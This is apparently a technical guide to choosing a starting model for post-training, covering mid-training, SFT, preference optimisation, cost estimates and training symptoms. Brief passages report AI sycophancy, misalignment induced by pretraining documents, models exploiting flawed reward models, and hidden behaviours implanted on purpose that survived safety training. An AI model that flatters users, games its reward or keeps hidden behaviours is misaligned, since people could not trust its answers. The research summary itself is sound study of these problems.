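The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data and repeated the reinforcement learning. Models trained on two collections of mathematical web pages scored only slightly differently before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the one trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro had improved substantially, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus had gained little and its answers still reached the length limit. Adding worked solutions with long reasoning helped further, but made training unstable until the researchers raised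 the answer length limit in stages.

In a longer run, the checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mainly web text, then 20 billion more that included long worked solutions, short ones or a mixture, depending on the version. The table gives the average accuracy of the three-billion-parameter models on four mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning.

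| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 21.7% |
| Then long solutions | 23.5% |
| Then short solutions | 25.5% |
| Then a mixture | 27.3% |

The version with long solutions scored lowest of the three before reinforcement learning but was the best of them afterward, performing about as well as Qwen2.5 3B. A team that chose by those earlier benchmark scores would have picked a slightly worse starting model. With one billion parameters, however, the long version scored lowest before reinforcement learning and still did slightly worse after it.

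Reasoning models from DeepSeek wrote the long solutions, so some of the benefit comes from imitating a stronger model. The recipe also used more than 25,000 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues' continued pretraining, though it was meant to improve mathematical ability in general rather than performance on one game.

### Does the benefit survive fine-tuning?

Most developers would run SFT after mid-training, which might teach the model the same things. Singhal and colleagues tested this on coding tasks, where programs check the result, by giving identical SFT to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models with and without mid-training. Lightning has 30 billion parameters and had 500 billion tokens of mid-training. Super has 120 billion parameters and had 280 billion. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

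| Benchmark | Lightning, without | Lightning, with | Super, without | Super, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE | – | – | 11.7 | 15.7 |

The smaller model gained on all three of its benchmarks. The larger one gained clearly only on DeepSWE, which has the hardest tasks. Every comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues put the larger model's variation between runs at about one point on Verified and Pro, so its loss on Pro is at least as convincing as its gain on Verified. They do not regard the losses as consistent, because the model did not score lower on either of those benchmarks after a shorter SFT stage.

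In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, most of the gain from mid-training disappeared when the researchers left out the recorded agent sessions. After SFT, the Lightning model solved 59.7% of Verified tasks without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training that excluded the sessions, and 63.5% with mid-training that included them. Since the SFT data consisted of similar sessions, mid-training may partly have worked as additional SFT. The researchers did not compare mid-training with using the same tokens for longer SFT or pretraining.

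The same experiment did show that mid-training helped outside the usual test conditions. An agent needs a harness, software that passes its commands to tools and returns the results. Averaged over six harnesses, the model solved 59.8% of Verified tasks with mid-training and 48.1% without it, and the largest gains came on harnesses where the model had been weak. For a team that can't predict which harness people will use, this may matter more than a few points in a single harness.

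Mid-training can also damage abilities that its target benchmarks don't measure. NVIDIA chose Lightning's learning rate because it favoured coding agents, but training on 100 billion tokens at that rate lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 79.7% to 61.7%. Mid-trained releases from other developers may have similar gaps.

There is very little evidence on how NVIDIA's mid-training affects later reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of GRPO, with one random seed, on two versions of a Lightning model that had already been through SFT, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and one without. The mid-trained version led on SWE-bench Verified by 2.0 points before the run and 2.6 points after it. They say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain, and conclude only that the lead did not vanish when reinforcement learning began.

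The researchers compared recipes using short, identical SFT runs because automatic scores for the model before SFT did not predict coding results reliably enough to guide their choices. One of these scores measured how often the model exactly reconstructed a file from its edit history. Mid-training raised it from 0% to 26.8%, a far bigger change than any gain in the table.

### Having the skills is not enough

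In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements that might predict what reinforcement learning can do with a checkpoint. One is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution in a feasible number of attempts, which is close to coverage as used in earlier sections. The other is how reliably it performs each necessary step when told which step to take.

If both are high, reinforcement learning can make the model produce its existing solutions more often. If the model can do the steps but never combines them, it needs training in combining them, for example on demonstrations of whole solutions. If it can't do some of the steps, it may need mid-training or SFT to learn those first.

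Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations, and a program checked every intermediate result. Qu first fine-tuned three small models on different examples, then ran GRPO on each fine-tuned model with three random seeds. Each cell below shows the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts before GRPO, followed by the percentage solved in one attempt after it.

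| Examples in fine-tuning | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving the digit, then 300 combinations | 3 → 17 | 2 → 23 | 9 → 40 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both separately, then 100 combinations | 18 → 45 | 63 → 98 | 7 → 31 |
| Both separately, then 300 combinations | 89 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 53 → 87 |

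Models that learned the operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but two of the three never learned to combine them. Models that were trained on addition only within combinations failed nearly every test of addition by itself, but all three still improved. For the two Qwen models, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts ranked the checkpoints in the same order as final accuracy, while skill at the separate steps did not. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring the steps adds any predictive power.

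Even with the better measurement, a score of zero on a small test set doesn't prove that training will fail. Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but it still reached 48%. The training logs showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and those rare successes seem to have been enough to start learning.

These tasks are very simple, and a task like "give good advice about sleep" would be much harder to split into steps. Still, the experiment plausibly explains why two pretrained models with equally poor scores can respond differently to the same training.

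### Differences between families on chat

Meng and colleagues compare model families after preference-based fine-tuning, which is rare. They fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the same SFT data and then on the same preference comparisons. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. They adjusted the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers.

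Mistral led Llama 8.4% to 6.2% after SFT, but Llama led 18.2% to 15.1% after DPO. Llama also improved more on a harder set of technical questions, although it had led on those from the start. The pretrained model therefore seems to affect preference optimisation too, at least when a model is the judge. The gaps are much smaller than the one between Qwen and Llama on Countdown, perhaps because SFT had already taught Mistral and Llama to answer in a similar way.

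### Starting from a chat model

Meng and colleagues also started from the developers' own chat versions of the two models. They compared several algorithms, including DPO and their method, SimPO. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the preferred answer's score to exceed the rejected one's by a margin. It has no reference model, so the starting model supplies only the initial weights and, in some runs, the answers to be compared. The table gives win rates in percent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Arena-Hard is the set of technical questions.

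| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The chat models scored higher in every pair after preference optimisation. Their lead grew slightly on AlpacaEval 2 and shrank on Arena-Hard. Without further training, the Llama chat model scored about as well as the best model the researchers trained from its pretrained version, so starting from a chat release can save a lot of work.

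The chat models and the SFT-only models also trained on different preference data. The SFT-only models used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by many other models, ranked by GPT-4. For the chat models, Meng and colleagues kept the questions but had each model write five new answers, and a small ranking model chose the best and worst. They attribute the chat models' advantage to both better starting models and better preference data. No run combined one group's starting model with the other group's type of data, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

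People have judged one model trained this way. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a stronger reward model to rank its answers. The new version placed 25th on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, up from 36th for the original. Preference optimisation can therefore make users rate a finished chat model more highly. The experiment didn't also train from an SFT-only model, so it doesn't show which starting point leads to the model people prefer.

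### Why borrowed comparisons fit badly

Meng and colleagues regenerated the answers because other models' text may be unlike what the chat model would write. Suppose a chat model gives each token of its own answers a typical probability of 70%, but each token of another model's answers only 30%. A 200-token answer then has a log-probability of about −71 if the chat model wrote it and −241 if the other model did. With β = 0.1, changing the log ratio between the two answers in a pair by 30 nats is enough for DPO to assign 95% probability to the correct preference. Even if the preferred answer gained all 30 nats, its log-probability would rise only to −211, and the model would still practically never write it. The answers the chat model does write could change only indirectly, through weights that different answers share.

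The borrowed answers may also be worse than what the chat model already writes. Even if a comparison correctly ranks a fair answer above a poor one, raising the fair answer's probability doesn't help a model that usually gives a good one. Older datasets have this problem more often, because their answers come from weaker models.

Regenerating the answers solves both problems but discards the original judgements, which are expensive to replace if people made them. A team can instead train a reward model on the old comparisons and use it to score the chat model's new answers, though the reward model may misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. If the reward is checkable, a test can score the new answers.

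### What a chat model brings with it

A team that starts from a released chat model doesn't have to collect demonstrations, and may not have to collect a large set of comparisons either, but it inherits decisions it may not agree with.

Refusals are the clearest case. Suppose a chat model refuses 98% of a type of request that its new developers want answered. Only 4% of pairs sampled from it would contain a real answer, and only 15% of groups of eight would. Training would have few answers to reinforce, and a KL penalty towards the original model would discourage any move away from refusing. A few demonstrations of real answers would probably fix this faster than comparisons, although they might also weaken refusals that the developers want to keep.

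The style a checkpoint passes on is harder to notice. If a chat model nearly always uses headings and bullet points, labellers seldom get to choose a plain paragraph. Its developers may also have optimised it against a flawed reward model, in which case its answers already exploit those flaws when the new team starts. The KL divergence from the chat model won't reveal this, because it measures only the changes made by the new training.

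The choice depends mostly on how closely the wanted behaviour resembles the chat model's. The released chat model is likely to be the stronger start for a general assistant that needs a better tone or fewer mistakes. A team has more reason to start from a pretrained model and do its own SFT if it wants a very different character or refusal policy, or if it needs to know where a behaviour came from, as many researchers do.

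### Traits that later training may leave in place

Starting from a pretrained model avoids another developer's preferences but not the habits in the pretraining text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it is better to correct bad habits during pretraining or afterwards. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. In place of human judgments, they used three automatic scorers, one each for offensive text, personal information and breaches of the Python style guide.

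The most successful method was conditional training. The researchers put a marker before each sentence or line of code, labelling it good or bad according to its score, and trained the model on all the marked text. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. This way the model could learn from bad text without imitating it. The average probability that its output was offensive was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

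For comparison, they took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and used the feedback only for the rest. Pretraining with feedback throughout gave better scores on all three tasks. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback on the second half and 0.0023 in the remaining run. (The paper gives the last run as 3.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning, which must be a slip, since that is the whole training set. Its set-up says 300 million.)

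The gap widened when the researchers had another model search for prompts that would draw out personal information. It took ten rounds of this search for the model trained with feedback throughout to leak as much as the fine-tuned model did after one.

These results suggest that fine-tuning a model to suppress a habit is less effective than preventing the model from learning it. But the models trained with feedback throughout also received two to ten times as much feedback, so the amount may matter more than the timing. The fine-tuning in this comparison was supervised training on scored text, not RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised training. The models were also tiny by current standards.

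Later work tested misalignment, a trait closer to what worries safety researchers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them.

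Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user seems to believe, may also predate preference optimisation. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) found similar levels of it in Anthropic's large models with and without RLHF. That would mean RLHF neither created nor removed the trait. The finding may not hold for other model families. In a 2023 post, the blogger nostalgebraist reported finding no sycophancy in OpenAI's pretrained models, at any size, on one of the same tests.

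Researchers have also implanted hidden behaviours in models on purpose and found that some survived safety training.

Other evidence shows that post-training can greatly change inherited traits. GPT-3 had learned many common misconceptions from the web, and on questions designed to expose them, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers much more often than GPT-3 did. Gandhi and colleagues added a missing reasoning habit to Llama with a little fine-tuning. Removing habits was almost as easy, since Qwen stopped using its own after fine-tuning on solutions with empty reasoning. Reinforcement learning on Countdown then strengthened the habits that helped and weakened some of the others.

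Training can also suppress a trait in some conditions and leave it available in others. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

Post-training seems most likely to change a trait that shows up in the sampled answers and affects their reward. The Countdown habits met both conditions. Sycophancy also shows up in answers, but labellers who like being agreed with may reward it. A habit that only unusual prompts bring out may never appear during training, in which case no comparison or test can penalise it.

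## Testing the candidates and choosing among them

No published measure reliably predicts which starting model will perform best after fine-tuning, so a team has to test the candidates on its own prompts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models (2026)* concludes that choosing a base model means considering both how it performs now and how it responds to further training. The team can test current performance by sampling answers from each candidate, which takes little compute, and test the response to training with short pilot runs.

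### Sampling before training

A small team can compare a pretrained, a prompted and a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) candidate in a few days.

1. Draw about 300 prompts from the intended use. Include some that training will use, since Qu's experiments showed that a small held-out set can miss rare successes.
2. Write down what counts as an acceptable answer before reading any.
3. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from each candidate, with the template, temperature and length limit planned for training.
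4. Measure the share of answers that end properly, the share that are acceptable, the share of prompts with no acceptable answer, the spread of reward within each prompt, and the number of distinct answers.

Three candidates produce 14,400 answers, too many for a small team to read. People can judge one answer per prompt from each candidate, which estimates each candidate's share of acceptable answers with a standard error of at most three percentage points. A judge model can label the rest once the team has checked it against people. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Human or Synthetic?*, using 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, two of the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge model's choices matched one researcher's 72% of the time and the other's 76%. On summaries, the researchers agreed 60% of the time, and the model's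 choices matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time. The model looks about as reliable as another person, but with so few comparisons each figure could easily be off by six or seven points.

A program can count the answers that hit the length limit or break off mid-sentence. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, the share that broke off rose from 5.5% to 17.5% with more training data, while the win rate, as scored by a model judge, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. They treat a sharp rise as a reason to run a full evaluation, but they don't take a steady rate as proof that the model has no problems.

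If a candidate had the same 3% chance of an acceptable answer on every prompt, 61% of prompts would have none in 16 attempts. At 25%, only 1% would. If the share of prompts with no acceptable answer is much higher than the candidate's average success rate predicts, the candidate does well on some kinds of request and fails completely on others. An unreliable judge can hide such failures. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, a model that never gives a good one will still appear to succeed at least once on 56% of prompts. People should therefore check the accepted answers on prompts where the judge accepted only one or two.

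The team measures the spread of reward by taking the standard deviation of the 16 scores for each prompt and averaging it over the prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? (2025)* proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers a starting model is likely to write. Its lower bound on the training time rises as the average variance of those scores falls. But if a large spread comes mainly from the gap between answers and non-answers, training will mostly teach the model to answer at all, so the team should also measure the spread among acceptable answers.

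The number of distinct answers is of little use unless the team counts only acceptable ones, because a model that writes gibberish can produce many distinct answers. For mathematics, the team can count different solution methods. For open-ended text, a person or a model can group answers that make essentially the same points.

### Short pilots at equal KL

The two best candidates then go through a short version of the planned optimisation, with the same prompts, algorithm and settings. If the reward comes from a reward model, its training data should include equal numbers of answers from both candidates. Otherwise the reward model will probably score one candidate's answers more accurately than the other's.

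The team should save checkpoints often and compare the two runs at the same KL divergence, each measured from its own starting model. This prevents a run from scoring better only because it moved further. The total distances still differ because this measure excludes the distance covered by SFT, so the team should also compare the last checkpoints directly.

Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during the early part of RLHF. A team can use this to estimate whether the candidate that trails in the pilot would overtake the other in the full run. If one candidate's score rises from 0 to 1.0 over the first 4 nats and the other's from 1.0 to 1.5, the two would meet at 16 nats. This projects only the reward model's score, and people's judgments may differ from it.

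To detect overfitting, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one reward model and evaluated it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to optimise the policy gave higher scores. The method takes few extra resources, but both reward models learn any bias that the labellers share.

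The final comparison should therefore come from people, or at least from a judge model that played no part in training. With 300 head-to-head judgements, a candidate must win about 56% to be two standard errors ahead. Smaller tests are risky. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. Those runs used checkable rewards, and human judgements are usually noisier. If the candidates are too close to separate, the cheaper one is the sensible choice.

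### A worked example with 10,000 comparisons

In this invented example, 3% of a pretrained model's answers are acceptable, compared with 25% when the same model is given a prompt and 55% after SFT. The team plans to collect 10,000 comparisons, each between two random answers to the same prompt. If p is the share of acceptable answers, a pair contains exactly one acceptable answer with probability 2p(1 − p).

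| Starting model | p | One of each | Both acceptable | Neither acceptable | Cost per mixed pair at $1.30 a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 3% | 582 | 9 | 9,409 | $22.30 |
| Prompted | 25% | 3,750 | 625 | 5,625 | $3.50 |
| SFT | 55% | 4,950 | 3,025 | 2,025 | $2.60 |

The prompt makes the largest difference, multiplying the number of mixed pairs by more than six. SFT adds only a third more. Its larger benefit is to make pairs of two acceptable answers almost five times as common. A model can learn from these too, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. Lambert notes that models can learn from well-labelled pairs even when both answers are correct or both are wrong. A model can learn nothing from pairs of acceptable answers if they are only graded pass or fail. For an assistant, these pairs may be the most valuable, since they show which of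 two usable replies people prefer.

The number of mixed pairs doesn't measure a model's quality, because it is highest when half of the model's answers are acceptable. If 80% were acceptable, only 3,200 of 10,000 pairs would be mixed, and 6,400 would have two acceptable answers.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every prompt. If the prompted model succeeded half the time on half the prompts and never on the rest, its overall success rate would still be 25%, but it would produce 2,500 mixed pairs instead of 3,750. If it always succeeded on a quarter of the prompts and always failed on the others, it would produce none. The team can avoid this assumption by using the 16 samples to calculate the share of mixed pairs for each prompt, which is *a*(16 − *a*)/120 when *a* samples are acceptable, and then averaging over all the prompts.

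### What each start costs

Published times and prices come from very different tasks. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives times for summaries of book passages. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) measured how long people took to judge answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) did so for long answers to difficult requests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives the price of annotating data for a reward model. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) collected prices from earlier work.

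| Source | Writing one answer | Judging one pair |
|---|---|---|
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes, or 1.8 in sets of three |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | – | just under a minute |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | – | 7 minutes |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | – | $0.10–0.70 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | – | $1.30 (estimate) |
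| Lambert, for 2026 | – | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 |

Much of the time spent on a comparison goes to reading, so its cost depends heavily on the length of the answers. The prices for writing an answer look low for careful work, since a dollar per answer, at 6.5 minutes each, comes to about $9 an hour.

These times give a rough estimate of whether writing demonstrations saves time overall. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations take the model in the example from 25% acceptable answers to 55%. Writing them takes 108 hours at 6.5 minutes each. The team then needs about 7,600 comparisons to get 3,750 mixed pairs, instead of 10,000. This saves 73 hours if a comparison takes 1.8 minutes and 162 hours if it takes four. On mixed pairs alone, the choice between SFT and a good prompt is therefore close, but both are clearly better than the unprompted pretrained model, which would need about 64,000 comparisons.

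Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO, using models with up to eight billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more, giving DPO a larger share usually worked better. On summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpfulness, and the mathematics problems had known answers.

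Using models to write demonstrations and judge comparisons costs far less than using people. Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o prices of $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic pair, nearly all of it for judging, because their judge model voted 32 times on each pair. With a few hundred dollars' worth of these pairs, SFT followed by DPO achieved high win rates. Human comparisons became competitive on helpfulness only at a budget of $13,000, and remained behind on summaries. The final judge was another model, which may have favoured text that models wrote and selected. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data later.

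Adding a prompt to every sample costs little for a small model. Training on 20,000 questions with 16 answers each would process 320 million extra tokens if a 1,000-token prompt were added to every sample. At the price Banerjee and colleagues give for an eight-billion-parameter model, $0.05 per million input tokens, that is $16. A 6,700-token prompt would cost $107. These prices are for generating text, and updating the weights with a long context costs more. An extra SFT stage also uses relatively little computation, but it gives the team another set of checkpoints to test.

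A team that buys human comparisons from a vendor needs to choose its starting model before the contract begins, because the compared responses should come from the current family of models. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one.

### A task with checkable answers

If the pretrained model already solves some of the problems, it should be the default starting model, with whichever template gives it the highest score. At a 5% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, which still leaves plenty of groups to learn from. At 1%, 85% of groups contain none, and it becomes worthwhile to use easier problems or a little SFT.

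Qu proposes a test to help decide what kind of support the model needs. The team gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the solution. If these steps raise the success rate sharply, the model can carry out the later ones, and a few demonstrations of whole solutions may be enough. If they don't, the model probably lacks a necessary skill.

If someone has already post-trained the same pretrained model, the resulting checkpoint is also informative. *What Will Post-Training Fix? (2026)* used such checkpoints to predict which problems a new run would improve on. For one pretrained model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual gains, compared with 0.28 for the best signal from the pretrained model. For another, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.16, respectively. These correlations are modest, but the predictions need only a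 few dozen samples per problem.

Teams that use DPO should be more willing to do SFT first. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B often answered without showing its working, and training it on 10,000 comparisons did little to change that. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT improved results by 15% to 20%.

If SFT is necessary, the team should try a checkpoint from the middle of it as well as the last one. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools (2026)* started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The runs from the first and last checkpoints collapsed, although the last checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the middle one. One difference was that the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software were about five times as far apart for the last checkpoint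 as for the middle one. Reinforcement learning relies on these probabilities matching, so a team can measure the gap before a long run.

### A general assistant

An SFT model is the best default for a general assistant, or a released chat model if it already behaves much as the team wants. Users' requests are too varied for one prompt to cover, and when training keeps the model close to its starting point, average quality matters more than occasional excellent answers. In the invented example, the SFT model also produces the most pairs in which people choose between two good answers. A team without demonstrations can start with a prompted model, as DeepMind did.

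The prompted model should stay in the test even when demonstrations are available, because training on a small or unsuitable dataset can make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with SFT and then DPO on human comparisons of summaries. With 230 examples, its win rate, as scored by a model judge, fell from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover the original rate. When they used preferences inferred from Reddit votes instead, all three of their models scored lower on helpfulness than they had before training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from SFT, which could be measured by testing the SFT model before starting DPO.

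### A narrow style task with few demonstrations

A prompted model makes more sense when there are only a handful of examples, which can show a style but may be too few for SFT. The prompted model can be one that has already been fine-tuned to follow general instructions. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to rewrite offensive or overheated arguments and had no paired examples. They tested four models of six to seven billion parameters with zero, one, four or nine examples, and after general instruction tuning. Three experts wrote the 14 example rewrites.

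The researchers chose a prompted, instruction-tuned LLaMA model as the starting model because it had the best combination of appropriateness, similarity to the original and fluency. They then trained it using PPO, with classifiers as the reward. Training only for appropriateness raised the share of rewrites that a classifier accepted as appropriate from 62% to 96%. People ranked that version's rewrites first among six sets, ahead of those written by people, and ranked the starting model's fifth.

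The study by Ziegenbein and colleagues shows that a prompted start can work for rewriting text to make it more appropriate. However, they ran PPO from only one start, and they say the effect of the start on the final result is largely unknown. The people in the study also cared more about appropriateness than about staying close to the original. On appropriateness alone, an instruction-tuned BLOOM model would have been the better choice. A team should therefore ask people to judge some samples before deciding how to combine several scores.

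### Creative writing where variety matters

The right starting model depends on whether users will see one piece of writing or several. Suppose 55% of an SFT model's stories are acceptable, but nearly all of them follow one of two plots. Suppose also that only 25% of a prompted pretrained model's stories are acceptable, but almost all have different plots. Sixteen samples would give about nine acceptable stories with two plots from the SFT model, and about four, each with its own plot, from the prompted model. A tool that offers writers several ideas should start from the prompted model, or from one with light SFT on very varied demonstrations, while a product that shows a single story would do better with the SFT model.

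Preference optimisation won't restore the missing variety by itself. A labeller comparing two stories can't tell that the model writes the same story for everyone else, and a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect the repetition either. Variety therefore depends mostly on the reference model and the KL penalty. None of the budget experiments above included creative writing, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

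### When to use different models for sampling and reference

The same model should normally be both the starting point and the reference. In PPO and GRPO, the model being trained generates the answers, so using two models means starting from one and keeping the other as the reference. Using two makes sense when SFT has made the model usable but its answers too uniform. The team can start from the SFT weights, so that most samples are acceptable, and use the prompted pretrained model as the reference. The best reachable model is then a reweighted version of the prompted pretrained model, whose answers are more varied. However, the KL penalty is above zero from the first step, and it may bring back some of the pretrained model's faults along with its variety if the reward doesn't discourage them.

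A prompted reference can also replace a separate distillation stage. If the reference is given the prompt but the model in training is not, the KL penalty is β times the quantity that on-policy context distillation minimises. The penalty then pulls the model towards the prompted behaviour while the reward improves it. This works poorly if the unprompted model rarely gives a real answer, because nearly all the early samples will be bad.

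With DPO, a team might sample from several models or prompts to get more varied pairs, as long as the reference model gives those answers reasonable probability.

### Symptoms during training

A bad run can have causes other than the starting model. When the reward stays at zero, Verma first checks whether rewards vary within a group, whether the program that extracts answers works, and whether the format reward is at fault. This advice comes from small runs with checkable rewards, but reading some of the raw answers is a good first step with any reward.

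If the reward model gives all the answers almost the same score, *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase (2025)* proposes adjusting the rewards to increase their variance under the starting model. This may speed up training, but it can't help if the reward model's scores don't reflect which answer is better.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the start | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero on a checkable task | It almost never solves the problems | Use easier problems, or short SFT on whole solutions |
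| Reward rises very slowly | Its answers to each prompt are too alike, or look alike to the reward model | Use an earlier SFT checkpoint, or retrain the reward model on this model's answers |
| Answers run to the length limit or continue with the user's next message | It hasn't learned to stop | Add a prompt or brief SFT, and penalise missing endings once some answers end properly |
| More answers break off mid-sentence | SFT ran too long, or the demonstrations end badly | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and check the endings in the data |
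| pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls | SFT removed alternative solutions | Use less SFT, or several solutions per problem |
| Reward rises but people see no improvement | It is unlike the models whose answers people compared, or has to change too much | Collect comparisons of its own answers, stop earlier, or choose a start closer to the goal |
| KL penalty is high at the first step | Its weights, prompt or template differ from the reference model's | Match them, unless the difference is deliberate |
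| Training collapses after a good start | Too little or too much SFT, especially if sampling and training probabilities disagree | Try a middle checkpoint and update only on fresh samples |
| Nearly all answers are refusals or share one layout | It inherited the habit from a chat model or a prompt | Edit the prompt, add a few demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, or return to the pretrained model |
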